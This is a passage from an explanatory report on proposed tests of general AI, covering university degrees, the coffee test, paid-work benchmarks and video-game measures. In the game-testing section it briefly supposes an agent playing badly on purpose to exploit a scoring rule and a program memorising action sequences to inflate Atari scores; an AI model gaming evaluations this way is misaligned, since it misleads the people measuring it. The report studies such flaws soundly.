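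GPT-4 passed 13 of the 18 modules. It failed the other five because it couldn't pass their compulsory parts, which were laboratory skills in four modules and the viva in the final project. If passing those parts hadn't been compulsory, it would have graduated with an upper second, the second-highest class of British degree, but under the actual rules it wouldn't have got past the first year. This is the correlated failure described above, and a second attempt at the laboratory would have gone no better.

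GPT-4 lost marks for laboratory skills mainly because it couldn't enter the laboratory, so those marks are weak evidence of whether it understood experiments. It got nine out of ten for the written work on laboratory safety and risk assessment, and it handled measurement uncertainties well. Averaging exam and coursework marks can also hide a weakness. In first-year classical mechanics, GPT-4 scored 36% in the exam, below the pass mark of 40%, but 89% for coursework raised its module mark to 57%.

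Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, asked how little effort a cheating student would need. They used a compulsory third-year course on aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois, as taught in autumn 2024. They pasted about 115 pieces of work into the free version of ChatGPT and submitted its answers with only minor formatting changes. ChatGPT finished with 82.24% and the class averaged 84.99%, both B grades.

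ChatGPT's total mark combines very different results for different types of work. It scored 89.7% on exams, compared with 84.8% for the class, and nearly matched the class on homework. On the three programming projects it scored 64.3%, while the class averaged 81.0%. Its code basically worked but handled errors poorly and didn't fit the parts of a system together well. Its reports described methods well but gave weak justifications for design choices and included needlessly precise, unsupported numbers. Universities generally regard projects as the best preparation for real work, so this gap matters more than the projects' share of the marks suggests.

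All of these results are old and come from models far weaker than today's. In August 2026 a committee at MIT (2026) reported that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments used in the university's classes, and that this could weaken confidence in grades and credentials. Higher Ed Dive quotes the committee as saying that AI can give credible answers to "almost any written assignment" in the undergraduate curriculum. The committee didn't run a marked trial, but its members include professors who set such assignments. It's reasonable to assume that current models can pass the written part of a degree.

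They also need less help. In the Illinois and Hull experiments, a person had to find each task, paste it in and hand in the answer. That same month the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *智能体成“逃课神器”？* ("Have agents become a tool for skipping class?"), relayed a *New York Times* report that some American students now hand whole online courses over to AI agents. The agent does the coursework in the background while the student looks at a phone or plays games. This is very close to the online student test, although a person still enrols and the university thinks it is teaching that person. The online course was the third step in the 2019 blog list, which had put AGI "a long way from even the first step".

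Most of this research is about cheating, so its recommendations need to be read differently when the machine is the student. Pimbblet and Morrell advise universities to rely on supervised exams, vivas, presentations and tests of laboratory skill because GPT-4 can't undermine them. But a supervised exam is safe only because the supervisor keeps the student from using the machine. An enrolled machine would take the exam itself, and exams were ChatGPT's strongest area in Illinois. Of the four safeguards, tests of laboratory skill would most clearly be difficult for a machine openly enrolled today.

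### Robots with student status

A few universities have nominally admitted machines as students. In 2017 BINA48, a talking robot consisting of a head and shoulders, completed a course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. Unlike GPT-4 at Hull, it took part in classes, but it took only one course, whereas a degree would have required dozens.

Tsinghua University in Beijing presented Hua Zhibing as a student in 2021. Hua Zhibing is a virtual character built on a large language model, so it could not do physical laboratory work, and its developers were closely involved in its supposed education. In 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy formally admitted Xueba 01, a humanoid robot, to a doctoral programme in drama and film, a subject that requires it to use its body. The programme lasts four years, so Xueba 01 cannot have completed it yet.

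There is no sign that any of the three competed openly with human applicants for its place, so admission was largely ceremonial. None has earned a degree in the ordinary way. These cases show only that a university can enrol a robot if it wants to. GPT-4's marks at Hull, where it never enrolled, are much better evidence of ability.

### Passing without learning anything

Most human students know little about their subject when they arrive at university, so a degree is good evidence that they learned it there. A language model may have been trained on the textbooks, the lecture notes and many of the past papers before term starts, so it could pass every exam without learning anything there.

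The Illinois experiment suggests that the teaching contributed little. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried the questions with and without the relevant lecture notes. When ChatGPT was allowed several attempts in both cases, the notes raised its score by between 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the type of work. On the midterm exams, its score rose from 88.8% to 89.8%. The gain was also small on project code, where there was more room to improve and the score rose from 57.6% to 58.5%.

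ChatGPT also received the solutions to the midterms before it took the final. Most of the final's written questions were midterm problems with small changes, so a human student would expect to gain a lot from the solutions, but ChatGPT's score barely changed. A newer model might use the solutions better, but it would also start from a higher score and have less to learn from the course.

The odd pattern in GPT-4's Hull marks suggests the same thing. It averaged about 56% in the four first-year modules without a laboratory and 76% in the five taught modules of the final year. It failed the first-year exam in classical mechanics but scored 83% in a final-year exam on topics such as particle physics and superconductivity. Someone who learned physics in the order Hull teaches it would be unlikely to get these marks, because the later material depends on the earlier.

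Pimbblet and Morrell suspect that the training data explains much of this. For example, they suggest that the final-year questions may have come in fewer variations, or happened to match what GPT-4 had seen. GPT-4's mistake on a question about the current in a plasma fits that explanation well. It used the familiar school form of Ohm's law, V = IR, when the question needed the less common J = σE, which relates current density to the electric field. Bordt and von Luxburg had given a similar warning about their exam, whose questions resembled solved problems available online.

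A serious objection to this is that it holds machines to a different standard from human students. Universities don't usually care where a student learned something. A woman who teaches herself physics from library books and passes every exam at the first attempt deserves the degree, and no one would doubt her general intelligence because the lectures taught her nothing.

A human student's prior knowledge is evidence that she can learn, because she acquired it in a few years from a modest number of books. She could presumably learn law the same way. A model's developers trained it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that training usually ends before anyone uses the model. Its exam marks show that it knows a lot and can apply what it knows, which is impressive and useful. But they don't show how quickly it could master a subject missing from its training data, which is the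 ability most people mean when they call someone a good student.

Testers could fix much of this. They could give the machine the final exams when it arrives and enrol it only in the courses whose exams it fails. Or they could teach it material written after its training ended, or a subject the lecturers invented for the test. Either approach would restore something like the roadmap's fixed starting point.

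Testers could also run an experiment that is impossible with human students. On enrolment day they could copy the system, send one copy to classes for a year and leave the other switched off, then give both the same exams. The difference between their marks would measure how much the system had learned at the university. Judging from the lecture notes, that difference would probably have been a point or two for ChatGPT in the Illinois course.

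## Making coffee in a stranger's house and doing paid jobs

GPT-4 earned most of the marks for a physics degree without doing any laboratory work. A robot can't earn partial marks on the coffee test, because it either serves a drink or it doesn't. Adams and colleagues described the coffee test as a special case of Nils Nilsson's employment test. Nilsson's sample of jobs includes "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner", and the Foresight Institute noted that this job alone covers more than the coffee test.

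### From a remark to a protocol

Steve Wozniak expressed doubts about coffee-making robots in a 2007 interview, and J. Storrs Hall turned those doubts into a test for the 2009 roadmap meeting. In his write-up for the Foresight Institute, Hall called it a "pons asinorum" for AGI with a body. The phrase, which means "bridge of asses", is an old name for an early proof in Euclid that weak students couldn't get past. It suggests that a robot that can't make coffee isn't ready for anything harder. The published roadmap kept nearly all of Hall's wording but replaced this phrase with a comparison to the Turing test. That is a much bigger claim, because getting past an early hurdle doesn't show mastery of the whole subject.

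The robot starts at the door of a typical house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot must then complete six tasks.

| Step | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Get someone to answer the door | The robot must find a bell or knocker, or knock |
| Explain itself and wait for an invitation | The householder may be puzzled or nervous, and can say anything |
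| Find the kitchen | The robot has never seen the house |
| Find the coffee, a cup and the equipment | They may be in closed cupboards or unlabelled jars |
| Make the coffee to the householder's taste | The robot has to ask about taste, then use equipment that may be new to it |
| Serve it in another room | The robot has to carry a full cup past furniture and people |

The robot may ask questions, and in practice it has to, because it can't otherwise know how the householder likes their coffee. Nobody may help it physically, so the householder can point at a cupboard and say the coffee is in there, but can't open the door.

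Hall thought the main advance would be coordinating all these skills. Robotics researchers usually define a task and arrange the equipment before the robot starts. In an unfamiliar house, according to the roadmap, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

The protocol has no time limit, no standard for the coffee and no rule about how many homes to try. The choice of home matters a lot, because one kitchen may have a kettle and instant coffee, another a capsule machine with one button, and a third an espresso machine and a grinder. The nearest thing to a pass mark is Hall's guess that a ten-year-old who had spent a week watching and practising in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of others.

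Testers would need a lot of homes to show that a robot could match this. A robot that fails in a quarter of homes still has about a 6% chance of succeeding in ten out of ten (0.75^10). The robot must also complete all six steps, so one that manages each step in 90% of homes, with independent failures, will serve coffee in only about 53% of them.

### How far robots have got

By December 2026 no robot appears to have attempted the whole protocol. Several have done parts of it, mostly in rooms their builders knew.

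Some coffee robots talk to customers or handle cups, but not both. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) describes a robot barista that chats with customers, offers regulars their usual and starts the machine, but the customer must place the mug. The robot in *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) loads a capsule and a cup, presses the button and delivers the drink. Its builders made special dispensers, which ordinary kitchens don't have, so that it could grasp the cups and capsules. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid robot carried a cup to a coffee machine and put it in position, but it did this in a robotics laboratory.

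The best-documented attempt to use a language model to make coffee is from Edinburgh. In *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (2025), Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a seven-jointed robot arm. The user said they were tired and had friends coming for cake, and asked for a hot drink and a plate decorated with a random animal. GPT-4 chose coffee and divided the job into steps. It then wrote code for each step by adapting examples from the researchers' library of movements, such as scooping, pouring and opening doors. A camera located the objects, and a force sensor let the arm estimate how much water it had poured. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) emphasises that the arm could open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms and adapt if someone moved the mug.

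The researchers had given the system prior knowledge of how to use the kettle, the spoon and the door handle. In pilot work, its vision system sometimes confused similar-looking items used for hot drinks, so they avoided objects it handled badly. It always recognised the white cup under their experimental conditions, but only about 20% of the time when the robot's own gripper hid most of the cup. They kept the gripper within a space about 1.1 metres long, 0.6 metres wide and a metre high. Their comparison with an earlier method scored written plans for 80 requests, not drinks the robot had made. Mon-Williams and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a language model can plan how to make a drink and put prepared movements in order, but little evidence about how the system would perform in other people's kitchens.

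Memo, a wheeled robot from the start-up Sunday Robotics, has made espresso, which takes more skill than pressing a button on a capsule machine. TechSpot describes the robot at a countertop in Mountain View, California, filling the espresso machine's portafilter (the basket with a handle) with ground coffee and tamping it down.

The best evidence about robots in unfamiliar homes comes from chores other than making coffee. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a model built by Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, that turns camera images and instructions into movements for two-armed robots on wheels. In three real homes that had supplied no training data, they gave the robots short commands, such as to put the dishes in the sink or the clothes in the laundry basket. The model worked out the smaller steps itself, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The researchers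 report consistent success over ten trials per task, but their scores gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. Some of the remaining problems, including unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open, would also affect a robot making coffee.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that companies rarely showed robots coping with new homes and objects. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions, though Physical Intelligence's tidying robot often failed on its first try. They judged that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had the most complete dishwasher demonstration. Its robot loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash, but it didn't handle small cutlery, and Figure hadn't shown it working in new kitchens. Early in 2026, Figure also released a new control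 system, Helix 02, with videos of dexterity and full-body control. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter, called the videos "amazing". Videos selected by a company are weaker evidence than repeated trials in homes it didn't choose.

Progress has been faster than at least one expert expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for robots. He argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that folding laundry happened to suit existing techniques and that a general-purpose robot would need new ones. He thought the hardest challenges might take a year or eighteen months. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, including washing a window and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson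 then set harder challenges, such as catching a thrown egg, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

A robot could complete a challenge without being able to do the task reliably. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. The results still led him to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks humanoids have a very long way to go before they help people at home.

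Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, tested more directly whether robots can find the problems as well as solve them. They copied a room in a real home into a simulator and rearranged it into 50 layouts. Some tasks come with explicit instructions. In one of these, someone moves a coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. The four hardest scenarios, such as hosting guests or preparing dinner, have no task list, so the robot must work out what needs doing.

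The best system used GPT-6 Astra to plan and write control code, and called on a separate model trained on physical movements when that helped. It scored 42.5 out of 100 with explicit instructions but only 15.4 in the open-ended scenarios, even with credit for partial progress. The planners often chose sensible tasks, but the robots made frequent physical errors and got stuck retrying a single task. A simpler system, in which Astra wrote all the control code, scored 8.7 in a matched set of open-ended scenarios in simulation and 6.0 with a physical robot. The physical tests took place in the home that the researchers had copied for the simulation, so they already knew the house.

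*Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, December 2026) reports on a video of a humanoid cooking a burger from start to finish in one continuous take, played at four times real speed. Rivière and Denain had put cooking at the "early research stage" in February 2026, so this may be real progress. But the robot cooked for the company's own founder, whereas the coffee test requires a householder with no connection to the team.

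| Demonstration | What it has in common with the coffee test | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh arm (Mon-Williams and colleagues) | A spoken request, finding a mug, making coffee | The front door, finding the kitchen, a stranger's home, serving in another room |
| Memo (TechSpot) | Making espresso on a countertop | The front door, the introduction, finding the kitchen |
| π0.5 (Black and colleagues) | Handling dishes and drawers in new homes | The front door, the introduction, making and serving coffee |
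| Figure's dishwasher robot (Rivière and Denain) | Using cabinets, glasses and an appliance | The front door, the introduction, coffee, a new kitchen |
| Entries in Holson's challenges (Physical Intelligence) | Going through a door, using tools | The householder, finding things in a strange house, coffee |
| Household agents (Mao and colleagues) | Exploring, deciding what to do, handling coffee beans | The front door, the introduction, a home the researchers didn't know |

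### Whether a coffee specialist could pass

Hall trusted the test for economic reasons. He accepted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but said that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper. He concluded that the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn, and that such a robot could learn similar chores too. Adams and colleagues left out the built-in coffeemaker but agreed that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". They accepted that a robot could have a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but thought it would be prohibitive to program the movements for each one because worktops, jars and dispensers vary so much.

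This argument assumes the builder wants an affordable way to make coffee. But a company that wants to announce that it has passed a famous AGI test might be willing to spend far more than the coffee is worth.

Specialist robots have also become much easier to train since 2009, because engineers no longer have to write out each movement. A person can steer the robot through a task many times by remote control while a model learns to imitate the movements. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train a robot. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of data for most of Holson's challenges.

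The resulting skills are fragile, and Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase the data from nine hours to 900, or about 22 weeks of full-time work for one operator. This is a rough calculation, and two steps might not be enough for every kitchen, but a robotics company could afford to collect several times as much data.

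The π0.5 experiments give some support to both sides. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on housework from between 3 and 104 locations, and performance generally improved with more locations. In unfamiliar test rooms, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in those rooms. So about a hundred locations were enough for a handful of chores, and a team could presumably collect coffee data in a hundred kitchens.

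On the other hand, a model trained only on data from the same 104 locations did much worse. The omitted data came from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks and the web, and made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. Hall was probably right that the cheapest way to build a good coffee robot is to start with a broader system.

But "broader" here means several kinds of robot and many physical tasks, which is far less than the full range of things people can learn. A team could take such a model, train it further only on making coffee, and add an ordinary language model for the conversation at the door. The robot might then pass in most homes and still be unable to iron clothes. A pass would be strong evidence of a very capable robot, but much weaker evidence of AGI.

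Hall claims that a robot that makes coffee must also be able to learn similar chores. Testers could check this by having the householder ask for a boiled egg instead, after the robot arrives, and show it how to make one. Most ten-year-olds would manage this, but a robot trained only to make coffee would probably fail.

### Nilsson's list of jobs

Nilsson proposed the employment test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reproduces his sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, an employment listing. The jobs include financial examiner, roofer's helper, home health aide, geographer, tour guide and marriage counsellor.

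He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". But those things are done by many different people, and no single person does them all. A roofer's helper who knows no geography may be as generally intelligent as a geographer, because he could have trained as a geographer or for many of the other jobs. A machine with the abilities of one clever person might therefore score close to zero on its first day and gain a little with each training course.

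The score also depends on how testers count jobs. Geographer and retail salesperson each count as one job on the list, although there are far more retail salespeople. Weighting the jobs by workers or by wages would give different fractions. Someone also has to decide what "acceptably" means, since a hospital will expect more of a cleaner than most householders do.

Machines often take over most of a job but not all of it. Stretch, a warehouse robot made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. According to Rivière and Denain, an employee still has to bring the robot to the right place. Stretch might therefore score nothing on a test that counts whole jobs, even though it would score well on one that counts tasks.

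### Why the fraction isn't enough

Nilsson preferred a single system that could be taught the jobs on the list to a special-purpose system for each one. He advised starting with a system that has minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. The roadmap adopted a single teachable system as its goal, and its requirement R0, that new tasks must not need reprogramming, reflects much the same preference.

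His measure of progress can't show whether anyone has taken this advice. Suppose the list has 1,000 jobs. One company has written 600 separate programs that each do one job, and another has taught a single system to do 600 jobs. Both score 60%, but to add another job, the first company has to start a new engineering project, while the second only has to run a training course. Testers could capture the difference by also reporting how many hours of engineers' time each new job takes.

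Special-purpose machines can score highly on a test of paid jobs without being generally intelligent. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines now do much of that work, so they would do very well on a test based on the jobs of 1800.

Most handling robots in commercial use today are also specialists. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate from the clients. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows warehouse goods at close to human speed. Rivière and Denain attribute this kind of success to simple tasks and to surroundings that companies can design around the robot.

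Home cleaning would be a better sign of generality, because every customer's home is different. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported in October on a company betting that humanoids can do this work. How often people have to step in matters a great deal, because a service could satisfy its customers while people did the parts that require general intelligence. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations needed a remote operator.

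### Measuring paid computer work

Two tests launched in autumn 2025 come close to measuring Nilsson's fraction for work done at a computer. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons.

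The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. When the index launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects.

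Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither number describes what they can do today. But the tests were only about a month apart, and the gap between their results shows how much scores depend on the unit of work. A GDPval task is a single request that comes with the files needed to answer it. A freelance project took a person about 29 hours on average, often involved several kinds of file, and could be rejected for one serious flaw. If the same models can score about 48% on tasks and 2.5% on projects, anyone claiming that AI can do half of paid work needs to specify whether they mean tasks or projects.

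Both tests also leave out much of what a job involves. GDPval gives the model one attempt at each task, with no chance to ask the client what they meant, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on working with a client or a team. Neither test includes a period of training, so neither measures whether a machine can learn to do things it can't already do.

### Making a million dollars or learning to take calls

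Mustafa Suleyman's Modern Turing Test replaces the list of jobs with a single task, turning $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find out what sells, design a product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, with little human help. The test is attractive because the result depends on customers, who have no reason to favour the AI.

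Luck is a serious problem, though. A gambler who stakes everything on fair bets has a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before going broke. Retail differs from gambling, but if a developer ran a thousand copies of a mediocre system, each with a different product, some would probably succeed, and the developer could publicise only those. Requiring the same system to succeed three times in a row would help, since the gambler would have only a one in a thousand chance of doing that.

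Even then, a system built only for online selling might pass. Failing would also prove very little, because most people would fail too, including many good shopkeepers. The test measures commercial value better than it measures general intelligence.

Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test keeps more of Nilsson's idea. Ng would give a machine or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. Over several days, for example, a judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with continuing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

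Ng wants the judge to keep the work secret beforehand because AI teams end up tuning their models to any fixed set of questions, at least indirectly. The training period is just as important because it lets the machine learn from instruction and correction, as a new employee does. None of the other tests of paid work described here gives the machine that chance.

How strongly a pass is evidence of learning depends on the job and on the human used for comparison. The machine may already know the work from its training data, as it may with a degree. If the professional has answered phones for ten years, the test mainly compares existing skills. The judge could avoid both problems by inventing a company with unusual products and rules, and comparing the machine with a capable person who is also new to the job.

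One job is also a small sample, so a convincing result would require several judges with very different ideas. Ng thinks the test would be useful even if every system failed, because that would deflate exaggerated claims about AGI. A pass would apply only to remote work, and about half the jobs in Nilsson's sample require manual work, including dishwasher, small engine repairer and housekeeper.

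## Learning video games the machine has never seen

In Andrew Ng's test, the judge has to invent a job each time and then spend days supervising it. Video games provide new tasks with much less work, because thousands already exist, most keep score automatically, and a computer can run them without a judge.

In the roadmap's video-game scenario, Adams and colleagues wanted a machine that could learn to succeed at a wide range of games, including some that its developers didn't know about before the competition. The machine would receive only picture and sound, and act only through a controller. It couldn't look at a game's code or internal state, so it would have to work out what the game was about by pressing buttons and watching what happened. The organisers would convert every game's score into the same signal, a kind of artificial pleasure or pain, to give the machine feedback and a reason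 to play well.

Testers would record how much the machine achieved in each game and how long it took to learn. Learning time matters because a machine that reaches 10,000 points after an hour is a far better learner than one that needs a year. Adams and colleagues didn't explain how to combine the two measurements, and they set no pass mark. They thought that even Pong, a simple table-tennis game, might be too hard for a first game. They put three-dimensional games, such as the shooter *Half-Life*, at the other end of the range.

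### A formula for general intelligence

The video-game test also has a mathematical version. It starts from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. A video game is also an environment, with the screen as the observation and points as the reward.

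Their formula adds up an agent's performance in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment, including its rules and rewards |
| E | All environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
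| V(μ, π) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20 bits. Some environments have to count more, because nobody can spread equal weights over an infinite number of them. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well in the environments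 with the most weight.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence because it plays only chess, which has a small weight in the measure. They argue that even a crude program that recorded which action had brought the best reward after each observation would score higher, since this helps a little in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Finding K(μ) means checking whether any shorter program would describe the environment. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and no general method can determine which will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which attempts a practical version. The formula also leaves out thinking time, so two agents that make the same moves get the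 same score even if one needs a billion years for each move.

Researchers also disagree about the weights. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) agree that "all tasks" means nothing until someone specifies how likely each task is. But they describe alternatives, such as weighting tasks by the complexity of their simplest solution, or using the tasks that people and animals face every day. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The disagreement matters because one machine could rank above another under one set of weights and below it under a different set.

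### From the formula to a set of games

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber tried to turn the formula into a test that people could run by limiting the environments to games and making three other changes.

The first was to use a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ). Here l(μ) is the length of the game's description, which needn't be the shortest possible, and τ(μ) is the time a computer needs to run the game once. With a base-2 logarithm, a game with a 1,000-bit description that takes 1,024 steps to run has a complexity of 1,010 bits, and doubling its running time would add only one bit.

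They also gave the agent a limited amount of time for each game, to divide between a learning phase and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't switch back. Its score is the average reward per completed game in the evaluation phase. These rules are meant to prevent distorted scores. If early games counted, agents would lose marks for exploring. If testers rewarded improvement instead, an agent could gain by playing badly on purpose at first. If they added up the rewards, a "hyperactive" agent could do well by rushing through a huge number of bad games.

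Finally, they replaced the infinite sum with a sample. Testers draw games at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), and average the agent's scores. The average needs no further weighting because simple games are already more likely to be drawn. If an agent earns 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.7 in five games, its estimated intelligence is 0.5. Testers can stop at any time, and the estimate becomes more accurate as they add games.

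The games come from a game description language, a notation that software can turn into a playable game. Schaul and colleagues wanted a language that expressed many kinds of game, described each one briefly, and produced few that were trivial or impossible. These aims partly conflict. Defining tic-tac-toe takes two pages in Stanford University's general language but six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. A specialised language also makes the test narrower, because success at random board games is little evidence of good reflexes or eyesight.

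They expected the objection that most random games would be meaningless. They answered that every agent would fail the impossible games and every reasonable agent would master the trivial ones, so the interesting games would determine the ranking. This is a good defence of the ranking, but the scores would still be hard to interpret, because a perfect agent would score at most 0.2 if 80% of the games were impossible. They suggested rescaling the results or screening the games beforehand.

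Another objection is that a test of intelligence shouldn't give the most weight to simple games. Schaul and colleagues replied that complex games are so much more numerous that their combined weight is still substantial. This is only partly true. The weights must add up to a finite total, so the most complex games can't count for much even together. They also replied, more convincingly, that a general agent should be able to handle simple situations, and that we might reasonably doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes.

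### Atari games and the tuning rule

The Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) uses existing games instead of generating new ones. It is software that imitates the Atari 2600, a 1977 games console with more than 500 original games. Commercial developers made those games for people, so they had no reason to favour any researcher's method.

A program normally sees the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The platform also reads the score, passes any change to the program as a reward, and signals when the game is over. A human player has to find the score on the screen and realise that it matters.

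Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers tune their methods on a few games and then test them on others, ideally only once and with no changes afterwards. They used five games for tuning and 50 randomly chosen games for testing. The separate test games proved useful because one of their methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the others.

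These test games were new to the method's designers, but the program learned each one separately, playing 5,000 practice rounds before the 500 that counted. The procedure therefore tests whether one learning method works on many games, not whether a machine that has learned 50 games can pick up the next one quickly.

The platform can also save a game and return to it later. A program can use this as a forward model, a simulator that shows what each possible action would lead to. Human players can only imagine the consequences. In the game *Asterix*, a planning program that used the simulator scored 290,700, while the best learning program scored 987 and a human beginner scored 620. The planner needed about 15 seconds of computing for each move, though the game normally allows only a small fraction of a second. An Atari score therefore means little unless we know whether the program could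 try out moves in advance.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that some researchers had broken the tuning rule by adjusting their methods using all the games, or even separately for each game. They also noted that almost every game on the console starts in the same state and responds identically to the same sequence of actions, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen.

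A program called the Brute, which searches for good sequences of actions and repeats them, averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix*, about twice as many as a deep-learning program that used the screen image as input. When "sticky actions" were introduced, giving the console a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, the Brute's average fell to 308, while the deep-learning program lost only about a tenth of its points.

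Machado and colleagues also wanted researchers to report scores at several stages of training. By then researchers usually trained a system on 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. Scores after 10, 50 and 100 million frames would at least give some idea of learning time, which testers were meant to record under the roadmap.

### A competition with secret games

Atari's library is public and fixed, so developers can always prepare for it. The General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, solved this problem by using new games. Levine, Congdon and colleagues set out the plan in *General Video Game Playing*, which proposed separate tracks depending on whether a program received pictures or a list of objects, and whether it had a simulator.

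The organisers write their games in the Video Game Description Language. As Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI*, a description lists the objects and how they behave, what happens when they collide, and what ends the game. One rule might make a key disappear when the player touches it. Each level is a separate text file in which each typed character stands for an object. Games in this language are much easier to produce than new Atari games, so the organisers could prepare ten for each test, with five levels each, and keep them on a private server until everyone had submitted a program.

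In the main track, a program never sees these rules, but it receives the position and type of every object, a record of collisions, the score, the available actions and a forward model. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, it loses the move, and if it takes longer, the organisers disqualify it. For each game, the organisers rank the programs by wins, then by score and then by speed. The top ten earn 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the program with the most points over all ten games wins the competition.

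The forward model, which simulates the game, removes much of the difficulty that people face when they play a new one. Someone who sees an unfamiliar red square has to touch it to find out whether it is treasure or poison. A program with a forward model can test that move in a copy of the game before choosing what to do, so it may never need to learn a general rule about red squares.

YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests from 2014 to 2018. Its high-level controller chose which of several sub-programs should play. Its developers didn't know the test games, so they couldn't write a routine for each one, although the design looks rather like the roadmap's "big switch statement".

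A learning track removed the simulator, and programs did poorly. In 2017, they had five minutes to practise three levels of each game before playing two others. The 2018 contest was easier because it published its three games and hid only some levels, but it drew only two entries, both from the same group. A program that pressed buttons at random scored higher than the winner on four of the nine hidden levels and tied on three, although it ranked lower overall.

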